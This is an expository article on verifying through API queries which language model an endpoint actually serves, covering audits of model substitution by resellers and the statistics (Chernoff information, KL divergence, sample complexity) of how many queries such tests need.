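# How many queries it takes to verify a black-box model

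## What a verifier can test by sending prompts

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to an API, a programming interface that a provider runs on its own machines, and get text back. The request names a model and the provider charges for that model, but the returned text doesn't prove which model wrote it. In black-box verification, a verifier sends prompts to the endpoint (the address that accepts requests) and uses the responses to decide whether the provider is running the model it claims to run. Each query costs money, so it matters how many the verifier needs.

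Providers have reasons to run something other than the model they advertise. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a smaller model costs less (for example, Llama-3.1-70B instead of the 405B version), as does a quantized copy, which stores the same model's weights at lower numerical precision. A provider under heavy load may also reroute requests to a less busy variant without intending to deceive anyone. Gateways resell access to many companies' models through one interface, and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists downgrading to cheaper models among their hidden behaviours, along with truncated prompts and inaccurate billing.

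### Why the name on the endpoint matters

A safety test or benchmark score describes the model that was tested, so it is of little use to someone whose endpoint serves a different one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that public benchmarks such as HELM evaluate models through third-party APIs. A published score may therefore describe a provider's altered copy of a model.

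Nobody knows how common substitution is across the whole market, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They audited "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to models like GPT-5 and Gemini, including in regions where the official providers do not sell. They found 17 such services by examining the code of research papers, and 187 papers had used at least one. They chose three that were popular, publicly accessible and broad enough in coverage, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends crafted prompts and compares the answers with a library of known models to find the closest match. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a model other than the advertised one. On three more, the name matched, but the answers were more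 than 1.25 times as far from the library entry as the official API's answers were.

Four of the 11 failures pointed to another developer's model. Two GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, while a GPT-4o-mini endpoint resembled Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek-Chat endpoint resembled Gemma-2-9B. The other seven pointed to a relative of the advertised model. Some of those look like downgrades, including two cases in which DeepSeek-Reasoner answered like the non-reasoning DeepSeek-Chat. But one GPT-5-mini endpoint matched the larger GPT-5, and saving money is an unlikely reason for that substitution.

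To measure LLMmap's error rate, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and passed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average, so most of the 11 flags are probably real discrepancies. LLMmap's identification of the substitute models is less reliable. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics benchmark, and a 9-billion-parameter model should have done far worse. It seems safer to conclude only that these endpoints did not answer LLMmap's prompts the way GPT-5 does, without naming the model they were running.

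The 46% also can't be taken as the rate for the market, because the three services were not a random draw from the 17. Their results differed a lot, with five, two and four failures out of eight. In an older measurement, from summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's released weights and found that 11 deviated. Their test also reacts to quantization and watermarking, so the 11 include altered models as well as replaced ones.

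Scores can differ greatly between an official API and a shadow API. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark, through the official API and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. In a jailbreak test, its harmfulness score was 0.90 on the official API and 0.67 to 0.68 on the shadow APIs, so a safety researcher using one of them would have judged the model safer than it is. Yet all three shadow APIs matched Gemini-2.5-flash in the fingerprint test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning budget cut, in which case even a correct identification does not guarantee the expected behaviour. Benchmark scores are also a poor test of identity, because different models can score similarly. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, scores within two points of it on the science benchmark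 GPQA.

### What the verifier gets to see

With text-only access, the verifier sees only the words the model returns. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models could often give a family name but succeeded less than 5% of the time on technical details such as size and precision. A hidden instruction telling the model that it was Llama, made by Meta, generally overrode even the family name. The verifier therefore has to look for statistical regularities in ordinary answers, but a later abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls text-based tests query-intensive and unreliable against subtle substitutions.

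Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes in one step. The verifier can then read this probability directly instead of estimating it by repeated sampling. In March 2025, by the count of Cai and colleagues, seven of 11 providers returned at least one log probability per token, while Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Providers can withdraw this feature, and several restricted a related one after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output scores. Log probabilities also vary somewhat from run to run on an honest endpoint, and according to the later abstract, this variation is enough to defeat the methods that rely on them.

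A verifier is in the strongest position when it holds the weights or shares the random seed used for sampling. It can use the weights to compute the probability of any response, and if it also has the seed, it can rerun the request and compare the outputs token by token, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. For providers that will not release their weights, Cai and colleagues discuss trusted hardware, which certifies the code it runs, and zero-knowledge proofs, which certify a computation without revealing the weights but still require a great deal of computation for large models. Both need the provider's cooperation. Text-only verification needs just an account and some money, so the number of queries matters most there.

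A verifier's access to the claimed model can differ from its access to the suspect endpoint. If the claimed model is open-weight, the verifier can run a private copy even if the endpoint returns only text. If the claimed model is closed, the best available reference is usually the developer's own API.

### A prompt defines a distribution

The same prompt, sent twice, will often bring back two different responses. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ is a response of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

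$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each factor depends on everything the model has written so far. Suppose a prompt asks for two coin flips, and the model writes "heads" first with probability 0.8. It then writes "tails" with probability 0.9, since people expect random sequences to alternate. The response "heads, tails" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.25 for two flips of a fair coin. For a fixed prompt, each model has one probability distribution over complete responses. The claimed model's is the reference distribution $P$, and another model's is the substitute distribution $R$.

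Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. The 0.8 probability of "heads" rises to about 0.94 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.67 at $T = 2$. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token.

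Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes sampling noise, but it also removes most of the evidence a verifier could use. If the claimed model answers "heads" 80% of the time when sampled and a substitute does so 55% of the time, both will answer "heads" every time at temperature 0, and repeating the prompt will not separate them. Gao and colleagues point out that greedy decoding compares only the most likely tokens and ignores the rest of the distribution. In experiments with prompts for random numbers and strings, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found that repeated queries added nothing at temperature 0 and helped most near temperature 1. A single greedy answer can still expose a substitute if its most likely token differs from the claimed model's.

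The endpoint's distribution depends on the model, the decoding settings, any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), and the provider's serving software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore cautions that when a text-only test finds a difference, it cannot by itself determine whether the provider swapped the model or changed something around it. The Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints are an example of the second case if the conjecture about their reasoning budget is right.

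Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{1277}$ possible sequences of 250 tokens, which is also far too many for a verifier to tabulate $P$ over. A verifier can avoid this problem by using prompts with few possible answers. Miao and colleagues ask the model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. Their standard audit sends 250 requests, spread over five such prompts.

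### Two hypotheses, two errors

In the simplest version of the problem the verifier knows both distributions and has to choose between two hypotheses:

- $H_0$: the responses come from $P$, and the provider is honest.
- $H_1$: the responses come from $R$, and another model is answering.

The theory is cleanest when both distributions are known, but in real audits the alternative is usually vaguer. Cai et al. and Miao et al. both define $H_1$ as the endpoint's distribution differing from $P$ on at least one prompt, which also covers a provider that sends only a fraction of its requests elsewhere.

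The verifier can flag an honest endpoint (a false alarm, with probability $\alpha$) or fail to flag a dishonest one (a miss, with probability $\delta$). Either error is easy to eliminate alone, since a verifier who flags every endpoint never misses a dishonest one. Keeping both probabilities low requires collecting more responses.

The queries must be independent, meaning that once the distribution is fixed, one response carries no information about the next. Each query starts with a fresh context, and each response is a new draw from the same distribution. The probability of seeing the responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(m)}$ is then $P(y^{(1)}) \times \cdots \times P(y^{(m)})$ under $H_0$, and the same product with $R$ in place of $P$ under $H_1$. Tokens within a response are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin therefore measure the size of an audit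 in calls rather than tokens.

Sample complexity is the smallest number of queries $m$ for which some test keeps the false-alarm probability below one chosen target and the miss probability below another. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives essentially this definition for any two distributions. This minimum does not depend on which auditing tool the verifier uses, though an inefficient tool will need more queries.

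Suppose the verifier asks for a coin flip, and the claimed model answers "heads" with probability 0.8 and the substitute with probability 0.2. The verifier accepts the model if most of the answers are "heads" and rejects it otherwise. Both error rates are 20% after one query, 10.4% after three, 5.8% after five and 3.3% after seven. If the targets are 5% each, the sample complexity is seven, because no test can meet them with six queries. If the substitute instead answers "heads" with probability 0.7, the same targets take roughly 200 queries, by the usual normal approximation. The number of queries depends mostly on how far apart $P$ and $R$ are. Chernoff information is the measure of that distance that determines how fast the errors shrink.

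## Why the error falls exponentially, and how Chernoff information sets the rate

Suppose the verifier asks the model to flip a coin. The claimed model answers "heads" with probability 0.5 and the substitute with probability 0.9. Zhang, Zhang and Qin include a similar prompt, a single binary draw, among the probes in their audit. The verifier knows both probabilities and considers the two hypotheses equally likely before the first query (equal priors). It wants to minimise the average of its false-alarm and miss probabilities.

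### The best test and its error

Start with one query. For each possible response $y$, the verifier has to settle on a verdict. If it answers $y$ with "substitute", it will be wrong whenever the claimed model produces $y$, which adds $\tfrac12 P(y)$ to the average error. If it answers with "claimed model", it adds $\tfrac12 R(y)$. The best it can do is pick the smaller of the two for every $y$, so the lowest possible average error is

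$$E_1 = \tfrac12 \sum_y \min\big(P(y), R(y)\big)$$

With the two coins, the verifier flags the endpoint on "heads" and passes it on "tails". Its average error is ½(0.5 + 0.1) = 30%.

The same argument works for $m$ queries if $y$ stands for the whole list of responses. The verifier computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the list under $R$ divided by its probability under $P$, and flags the endpoint if the ratio is above 1. Each "heads" multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each "tails" multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one "tails" cancels about 2.7 "heads". The ratio is above 1 exactly when more than 73.2% of the responses are "heads". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, thresholding the likelihood ratio is optimal for other priors too, with a different threshold.

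This gives the exact error for any $m$, but it doesn't show how fast the error falls. The error after one query doesn't show that either, because the minimum of two products is not the product of the minimums, so $E_m$ can't be computed from $E_1$. For example, the 0.5 and 0.9 coins give an average error of 30% after one query, and so does a pair of models where one always answers "heads" and the other does so 60% of the time. But the verifier needs 24 queries to get the error below 1% with the coins, and only 8 with the other pair.

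### The exponential bound

The way around this is to replace the minimum with something slightly larger that does multiply. For any two non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\min(a,b) \le a^{1-\lambda}\, b^{\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean, and a mean is never below the smaller of the numbers that go into it. Applying this to every term of the error formula gives

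$$E_1 \le \tfrac12\, Z(\lambda), \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y)^{1-\lambda} R(y)^{\lambda}$$

Now take two independent queries. The probability of the pair $(y, y')$ is $P(y)P(y')$ under one hypothesis and $R(y)R(y')$ under the other, and the double sum splits:

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \big(P(y)P(y')\big)^{1-\lambda}\big(R(y)R(y')\big)^{\lambda} = \Big(\sum_y P(y)^{1-\lambda}R(y)^{\lambda}\Big)\Big(\sum_{y'} P(y')^{1-\lambda}R(y')^{\lambda}\Big) = Z(\lambda)^2$$

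With $m$ queries there are $m$ identical factors, so $E_m \le \tfrac12 Z(\lambda)^m$. This step requires independence, which does not hold for the tokens within a single response.

The inequality holds for every $\lambda$, so the verifier can use whichever value makes $Z(\lambda)$ smallest. Chernoff information is minus the logarithm of that smallest value:

$$C(P,R) = -\ln \min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \sum_y P(y)^{1-\lambda} R(y)^{\lambda}$$

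and the bound becomes

$$E_m \le \tfrac12\, e^{-mC}$$

$C$ is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Each independent query with the same prompt adds $C$ to the exponent, so 20 queries carry exactly 20 times the Chernoff information of one.

The idea comes from Chernoff's *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952), which studies tests that add up one number per observation and compare the total with a threshold. The likelihood-ratio test takes this form when the verifier uses logarithms, adding 0.588 for each "heads" and subtracting 1.609 for each "tails". Chernoff showed that the probability of the total landing on the wrong side of the threshold behaves roughly like the $m$-th power of a fixed number. For the likelihood-ratio test with equal priors, that number is the smallest value of $Z(\lambda)$.

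Other priors change only the factor in front of the exponential. If the verifier assigns prior probability $\pi_P$ to the claimed model and $\pi_R$ to the substitute, the same steps give $\pi_P^{1-\lambda}\pi_R^{\lambda}$ instead of ½. Hellman and Raviv published this version in 1970. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II* prove that the exponent is the same for any prior that gives both hypotheses nonzero probability.

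### How many queries the coins need

For the two coins,

$$Z(\lambda) = \tfrac12\big(1.8^{\lambda} + 0.2^{\lambda}\big)$$

$Z$ equals 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ and is smaller in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at $\lambda \approx 0.458$, where $Z \approx 0.8937$ and $C \approx 0.112$ nats. Each query therefore multiplies the bound by about 0.894, reducing it by a little under 11%.

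To guarantee an average error of at most $E$, the verifier solves the bound for $m$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\big(1/(2E)\big)}{C}$$

For $E$ = 1% this is 3.912/0.1124 = 34.8, so 35 queries are enough. For $E$ = 0.01% it is 8.517/0.1124 = 75.8, so 76 are enough.

The exact error is easy to compute here because the test depends only on the number of "heads", which has a binomial distribution. At $m = 35$, the verifier flags the endpoint if it gets at least 26 "heads". A fair coin produces at least 26 with probability 0.30%, and the 0.9 coin produces fewer with probability 0.17%. The exact average error is 0.24%, about a quarter of the 0.98% bound.

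| Queries | Bound on average error | Exact false alarm | Exact miss | Exact average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| 24 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.75% | 0.94% |
| 35 | 0.98% | 0.30% | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| 62 | 0.047% | 0.0088% | 0.0089% | 0.0088% |
| 76 | 0.0098% | 0.0022% | 0.0012% | 0.0017% |

Getting the error down to 1% takes at least 24 queries, since 23 leave it at about 1.2%, and getting it down to 0.01% takes at least 62. The bound gives 11 more queries than necessary in the first case and 14 more in the second. This excess is modest for a formula with one number in it, and it becomes a smaller share of the total as the target gets stricter.

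A verifier that can tell the models apart at all needs few extra queries to become much more reliable. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% takes 41 more queries by the bound, or 38 by the exact count. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 20 more, so an error of one in a million requires 117 queries in total. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/error because each query reduces the error by a roughly constant factor.

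A small difference between the models takes many more queries to detect. Suppose the claimed model still outputs "heads" with probability 0.5, but the substitute does so with probability 0.55. The best $\lambda$ is now almost exactly ½, and $C$ is about 0.00125 nats, some 90 times smaller than before. The verifier needs about 3,100 queries to guarantee an error of at most 1%. Chernoff noted that when two hypotheses are very close, one can treat the terms of the sum as normally distributed. A normal approximation puts the actual error after 3,100 queries at about 0.26%, and the number of queries needed to reach 1% at about 2,150. The bound overstates the number of queries by about the same proportion as it did for the easier pair.

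For any two distributions that are close together, an approximation shows where the cost comes from. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the shortfall of $Z$ from 1 is half the sum of $(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{R(y)})^2$, and expanding the square roots gives

$$C(P,R) \approx \frac18 \sum_y \frac{\big(P(y)-R(y)\big)^2}{P(y)}$$

For a fair coin against one that lands "heads" with probability $0.5 + d$, the right-hand side is approximately $d^2/2$. Halving a small difference therefore quadruples the number of queries, so a substitute with a "heads" probability of 0.525 would take about 12,500 for the same 1% guarantee. The approximation is good at $d = 0.05$ but poor at $d = 0.4$, where it gives 0.08 instead of the true 0.112.

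A verifier can use these two scaling rules to decide how to shorten an audit. If an audit would take thousands of queries, relaxing the error target from 1% to 5% reduces the number by about 40%, according to the bound. Finding a prompt on which the two models differ by twice as much reduces it by about 75%.

### Why no other test has a better exponent

So far we have only an upper bound that falls as $e^{-mC}$, and the exact error in the table is always smaller than that bound. The error still can't fall at a faster exponential rate, and we can see why by looking at the responses that cause the errors.

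Let $\lambda$ be the value that minimises $Z$, and build a third distribution from $P$ and $R$:

$$M(y) = \frac{P(y)^{1-\lambda}R(y)^{\lambda}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Statisticians call $M$ a tilted distribution. For the two coins, $M$ is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.732, which is also the fraction of heads at which the verifier changes its verdict. If a run of responses looks typical of $M$, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the verifier can hardly tell which model produced it.

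Such a run is equally unlikely under both hypotheses. The probability that a fair coin produces about 73.2% heads in $m$ flips falls like $e^{-0.112m}$, and the same is true of the 0.9 coin. The rate in each case is a KL divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio between $M$ and the coin that was flipped, and for this $M$ both equal $C$. Any verdict the verifier gives on a borderline run will be wrong under one of the two hypotheses, and a better test can only change which one. So at least one of the two error probabilities falls no faster than $e^{-mC}$, up to factors that shrink more slowly than any exponential.

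The same distribution $M$ also accounts for the gap between the bound and the exact error. Write $\Lambda$ for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after $m$ queries, so that the verifier flags the endpoint when $\Lambda$ is positive. Rearranging the formula for the error gives an identity with no approximation in it:

$$E_m = \tfrac12\, e^{-mC} \times \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\min\big(e^{-\lambda\Lambda},\, e^{(1-\lambda)\Lambda}\big)\Big]$$

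The expectation is an average over runs of $m$ responses from $M$. The quantity inside it is 1 when the evidence is balanced and drops quickly on either side, so the expectation can't exceed 1, which gives the upper bound. Under $M$, each query moves $\Lambda$ up or down by an amount that averages zero. After $m$ queries, $\Lambda$ has spread over a range proportional to $\sqrt m$, so the chance that it is still close to zero is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$. The exact error therefore behaves like a constant times $e^{-mC}/\sqrt m$. For the coins, the expectation is 0.24 at 35 queries and 0.17 at 76. It shrinks too slowly to change the exponent, but it reduces the number of queries needed by about a dozen compared with the upper bound.

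*Information Theory and Statistics*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), gives an example of what the data look like when the test fails. Suppose the test must distinguish two normal distributions with the same variance and means of +1 and −1. A sample that fools the test looks like an ordinary sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the original variance, not like a mixture of the two. This normal distribution is the tilted distribution for the pair.

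In the coin example, too, most false alarms happen right at the threshold. With 35 queries, the test flags an honest endpoint if it returns 26 or more "heads", and 69% of those false alarms come from runs with exactly 26. A verdict based on 26 "heads" is therefore much less reliable than one based on 32, even though the test reports the same result in both cases.

The threshold's position also affects how fast the error falls. A verifier might set it at 70% heads, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. A fair coin is more likely to reach 70% than 73.2%, so the false-alarm probability falls at a rate of 0.082 nats per query. The miss probability falls faster, at 0.154, so false alarms come to make up most of the average error. To reach the same very small average error, this verifier needs about 37% more queries than one that uses the likelihood ratio. Chernoff introduced his index for this kind of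 comparison. The ratio of two tests' exponents gives the ratio of the sample sizes at which they perform equally well.

### What λ does, and when C is zero or infinite

The parameter $\lambda$ marks a position on a path between the two models. The tilted distribution is $P$ at $\lambda = 0$ and $R$ at $\lambda = 1$, and in between it favours responses that are reasonably likely under both models. For the coins, the path runs from 50% heads to 90%. As $\lambda$ increases, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to $P$ grows and the divergence to $R$ shrinks. Cover and Thomas define Chernoff information as the value of these divergences at the point where they are equal, which gives the same number as minimising $Z$.

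KL divergences don't add along this path the way lengths do. The divergences from the halfway coin to $P$ and $R$ are 0.112 each and sum to 0.225, while the divergence from $P$ to $R$ is 0.511. The MIT notes compare this to a circle, where the straight-line distances from a point on an arc to the arc's two ends also have a sum that depends on the point. So we can't find $C$ by halving a KL divergence.

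Chernoff information is symmetric, because swapping $P$ and $R$ swaps $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case no number of queries will help. Otherwise $C$ is positive, and enough queries will bring the error below any target. The verifier still has to choose its prompts carefully, because two quite different models can have the same output distribution on a particular prompt.

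At the other extreme, $C$ is infinite when no response is possible under both models. Every term of $Z$ then has a zero factor, and one query is enough to identify the model. If the models share even one possible response, $C$ is finite. For example, if the claimed model always returns "heads" and the substitute returns it 60% of the time, the smallest value of $Z$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.51 nats. A single "tails" proves substitution, but either model could produce a run of all "heads".

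Under greedy decoding on a fully deterministic endpoint, $C$ is zero on a prompt where the two models' answers agree and infinite on one where they differ, so the verifier's effort goes into finding a prompt where they differ. Sampling at a temperature above 0 without cutting off unlikely tokens gives every token some probability, so $C$ is finite and the verifier's effort goes mainly into repeating queries.

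When the verifier uses several prompts, as Miao and colleagues do when they spread 250 requests over five, the total Chernoff information can be less than the sum over prompts if the prompts have different best values of $\lambda$. The logarithms of the different $Z(\lambda)$ still add up for each fixed $\lambda$, but the test combines all the responses into one likelihood ratio, so the bound has to use the same $\lambda$ for every prompt. The loss is often small. For example, suppose a second prompt reverses the coins, so that the claimed model says "heads" with probability 0.9 and the substitute with 0.5. One query to each prompt then gives a total of 0.2231 nats, compared with a sum of 0.2248.

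Computing $C$ can be hard in practice. Nielsen (2011), in *Chernoff information of exponential families*, warns that the Chernoff bound is hard to calculate or even approximate. With a short list of possible answers, the verifier only has to search over one number, $\lambda$, but with free text it would have to sum over more responses than it could list.

If the only difficulty is choosing $\lambda$, the verifier can set it to ½. Any $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and at ½ the exponent is at least half of $C$, because $-\ln Z(\lambda)$ is concave and never negative. For the coins, $\lambda = \tfrac12$ gives an exponent of 0.1116 instead of 0.1124, which raises the number of queries that guarantees an error of at most 1% from 35 to 36.

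### Small numbers of queries and rare substitution

The upper bound $\tfrac12 e^{-mC}$ holds for every $m \ge 1$, but the asymptotic theory shows only that its exponent is optimal as $m$ grows. A verifier planning a real audit can't use that theory to determine how far the true minimum error could be below the bound at 20 or 200 queries.

A result by Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, does. They prove a lower bound on the error which, like the upper bound, factorises over independent samples. With equal priors it reads

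$$E_m \ge \tfrac18\, Z\big(\tfrac12\big)^{2m}$$

Together, the two bounds determine the sample complexity to within a factor of 4 for error targets up to about 3%. For the coins and a 1% target, they place it between 9 and 36 queries, and the true value is 24. The lower bound is a weak estimate of the error. At 35 queries it gives 0.005%, while the true error is 0.24%. It is more useful as a guarantee that no test, however clever, can reach the 1% target with only five queries.

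Unequal priors cause a bigger problem. The asymptotic theory suggests a rule of thumb of $\ln(1/E)/C$ queries for an average error of $E$. Pensia and colleagues find that this rule is right up to a constant factor when the priors are equal, under mild conditions. When one hypothesis is much rarer than the other, the rule can give far too high a number, and the number of queries needed can depend on which of the two distributions belongs to the rare hypothesis. Chernoff information can't reflect that dependence, since it is symmetric in the two distributions.

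The example also applies to auditing. Suppose the claimed model never uses a certain word in reply to a prompt, while the substitute uses it in 1% of replies. The verifier believes that one endpoint in 1,000 is dishonest. Passing every endpoint without sending any queries would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, so the verifier sets a stricter error target of 0.01%. The rule of thumb gives 917 queries, but 230 are enough. A single use of the word proves substitution, so the verifier never raises a false alarm, and it can meet the target by catching nine in ten dishonest endpoints.

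If the two models are swapped, the claimed model uses the word in 1% of replies and the substitute never does. No single reply from the substitute can then expose it, and each reply without the word shifts the odds towards substitution by only about 1%. Overcoming a starting presumption of 999 to 1 in favour of honesty therefore takes 917 queries. $C$ is the same in both cases, so the rule gives 917 for both, which is correct here but four times too high in the original case.

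Pensia and colleagues derive formulas that cover both situations up to constant factors. They also find that the simple rule becomes safe again when the target error is below the square of the rarer hypothesis's prior probability. With one dishonest endpoint in 1,000, that threshold is one error in a million. At that target, the two cases need 688 and 1,375 queries, and the rule gives 1,375. Few verifiers will ask for that much certainty, so when substitution is rare, the number of queries needed depends on the direction of the difference between the models as well as the size of that difference.

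## Unequal errors, many candidate models and stopping early

Chernoff information is the right exponent when the verifier wants both errors to fall together, considers only one rival model, and fixes the number of queries before sending any. If one of these conditions changes, the exponent or the number of queries changes, and in several cases a KL divergence replaces Chernoff information.

### Holding the false-alarm rate fixed

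The KL divergence from $P$ to $R$ is the average evidence per query in favour of $P$ when the responses really come from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}$$

For the coins with "heads" probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, KL(P‖R) is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats, while KL(R‖P) is 0.368 nats. "Tails" is the more informative response here, and the claimed model gives it half the time, compared with one time in ten for the substitute.

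Suppose the verifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants as few misses as possible. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, as stated in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2020), the lowest possible miss probability falls at rate KL(P‖R) when the false-alarm probability only has to stay below a fixed limit. In a long audit, an honest endpoint returns close to 50% "heads", so the verifier can set its threshold just above 50%. A substitute then passes only if its 0.9 coin lands "heads" about half the time, and the probability of that falls like $e^{-0.511m}$. If the verifier fixes the miss rate instead, it can raise the threshold to just below 90%, and the false-alarm probability falls at rate 0.368.

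The verifier gets an exponent of 0.511 instead of 0.112 by accepting more false alarms. With 35 queries, lowering the threshold from 26 "heads" to 23 cuts the miss probability about a hundredfold, from 0.17% to 0.0018%, but raises the false-alarm probability from 0.30% to 4.5%. The average of the two error probabilities rises from 0.24% to 2.2%. If the verifier keeps using its full 5% false-alarm allowance, that average stays near 2.5% however many queries it sends.

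The higher exponent also takes many queries to appear. At $m = 35$ the threshold is still 66% "heads", because a fair coin strays that far from 50% fairly often. For a 5% false-alarm limit and a 1% miss limit, the exact binomial calculation gives 18 queries, twice the estimate of 9 from the formula $\ln(1/\delta)/\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)$.

KL(P‖R) is infinite when the claimed model sometimes gives a response that the substitute never gives, like the word that appears in 1% of the claimed model's replies and in none of the substitute's. A verifier who flags the endpoint if the word is missing from all of 299 replies always catches the substitute and has a false-alarm rate just under 5%. This audit still takes 299 queries even though the exponent is infinite.

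### The trade-off between the two exponents

A verifier with a fixed $m$ can't have both 0.511 and 0.368. *Beyond Hoeffding and Chernoff* (2025), which is mainly about the quantum version of the problem, notes that the trade-off is strict as soon as both errors have to fall exponentially. Hoeffding's formula gives the best miss exponent when false alarms must fall at rate $r$ or faster:

$$E_{\text{miss}}(r) = \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R), \qquad 0 < r < \mathrm{KL}(R\|P)$$

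*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes the minimum geometrically. Among all the distributions within KL divergence $r$ of one model, the minimum is reached at the one closest to the other model. For the coins, that distribution is a coin whose "heads" probability equals the verifier's threshold, so moving the threshold traces out the whole curve.

| Threshold (share of "heads") | False-alarm exponent | Miss exponent |
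|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.511 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.311 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.154 |
| 73.2% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0 |

The two exponents are equal at the Chernoff information. The curve that relates them is steep near its ends, so requiring a false-alarm exponent of just 0.02 reduces the miss exponent by two fifths.

### Naming one model among many

An auditor often wants to know which model is answering, as well as whether it is the right one. Suppose there are $K$ candidates with known distributions $M_1, \dots, M_K$, and the verifier picks the one under which the responses are most probable. If the true model is $M_i$, the verifier can err only if some other candidate $M_j$ makes the responses at least as probable as $M_i$ does. By the same steps as in the two-model case, for a given $M_j$ this has probability at most $e^{-mC(M_i,M_j)}$.

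The probability that at least one rival wins is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). If $I_{\min}$ is the smallest Chernoff information between any two candidates, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong name}) \le \sum_{j\ne i} e^{-mC(M_i,M_j)} \le (K-1)\,e^{-mI_{\min}}$$

Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove a looser version that also allows for unequal priors. They sum over every ordered pair of models, which gives at most $K^2 e^{-mI_{\min}}$. Setting this equal to a target error $\delta$ gives

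$$m \ge \frac{2\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{I_{\min}}$$

With 17 candidates, a 1% target and $I_{\min} = 0.112$, that is (5.67 + 4.61)/0.112, or 92 queries. The tighter factor of $K-1$ brings it down to 66. (A single coin flip has room for only about four models this far apart, so the prompt would need more possible answers.)

The number of candidates matters much less than the distance between them. Going from 17 models to 1,000 raises the number of queries from 92 to 164. Adding one model as close to an existing candidate as a coin with "heads" probability 0.55 is to a fair coin raises it from 92 to about 8,200. If only one pair is at a distance of 0.112 and every other pair is at 0.5 or more, the sum in the bound has only one non-negligible term, and 41 queries are enough.

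Zhang, Zhang and Qin's results are consistent with this. They asked 17 commercial and open models for eight random digits and trained a classifier to name the model. It was right 69% of the time from one response and 96.5% from eight. With 45 models, it was right 85% of the time from eight responses and needed 48 to reach 96%. By the formula, a list of 45 should need only about a fifth more queries than a list of 17 at a 1% error target, so much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from more similar pairs of models on the longer list.

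The bound assumes that the true model is on the list. When it isn't, the verifier will still find a best match, which is one way a GPT-5 endpoint can be misidentified as GLM-4-9B. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested this by leaving a fifth of the models off the list and rejecting responses that weren't similar enough to those of any listed model. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of listed models, they rejected only 26% of the unlisted ones in the pool of 17, and 11% in the pool of 45.

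### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

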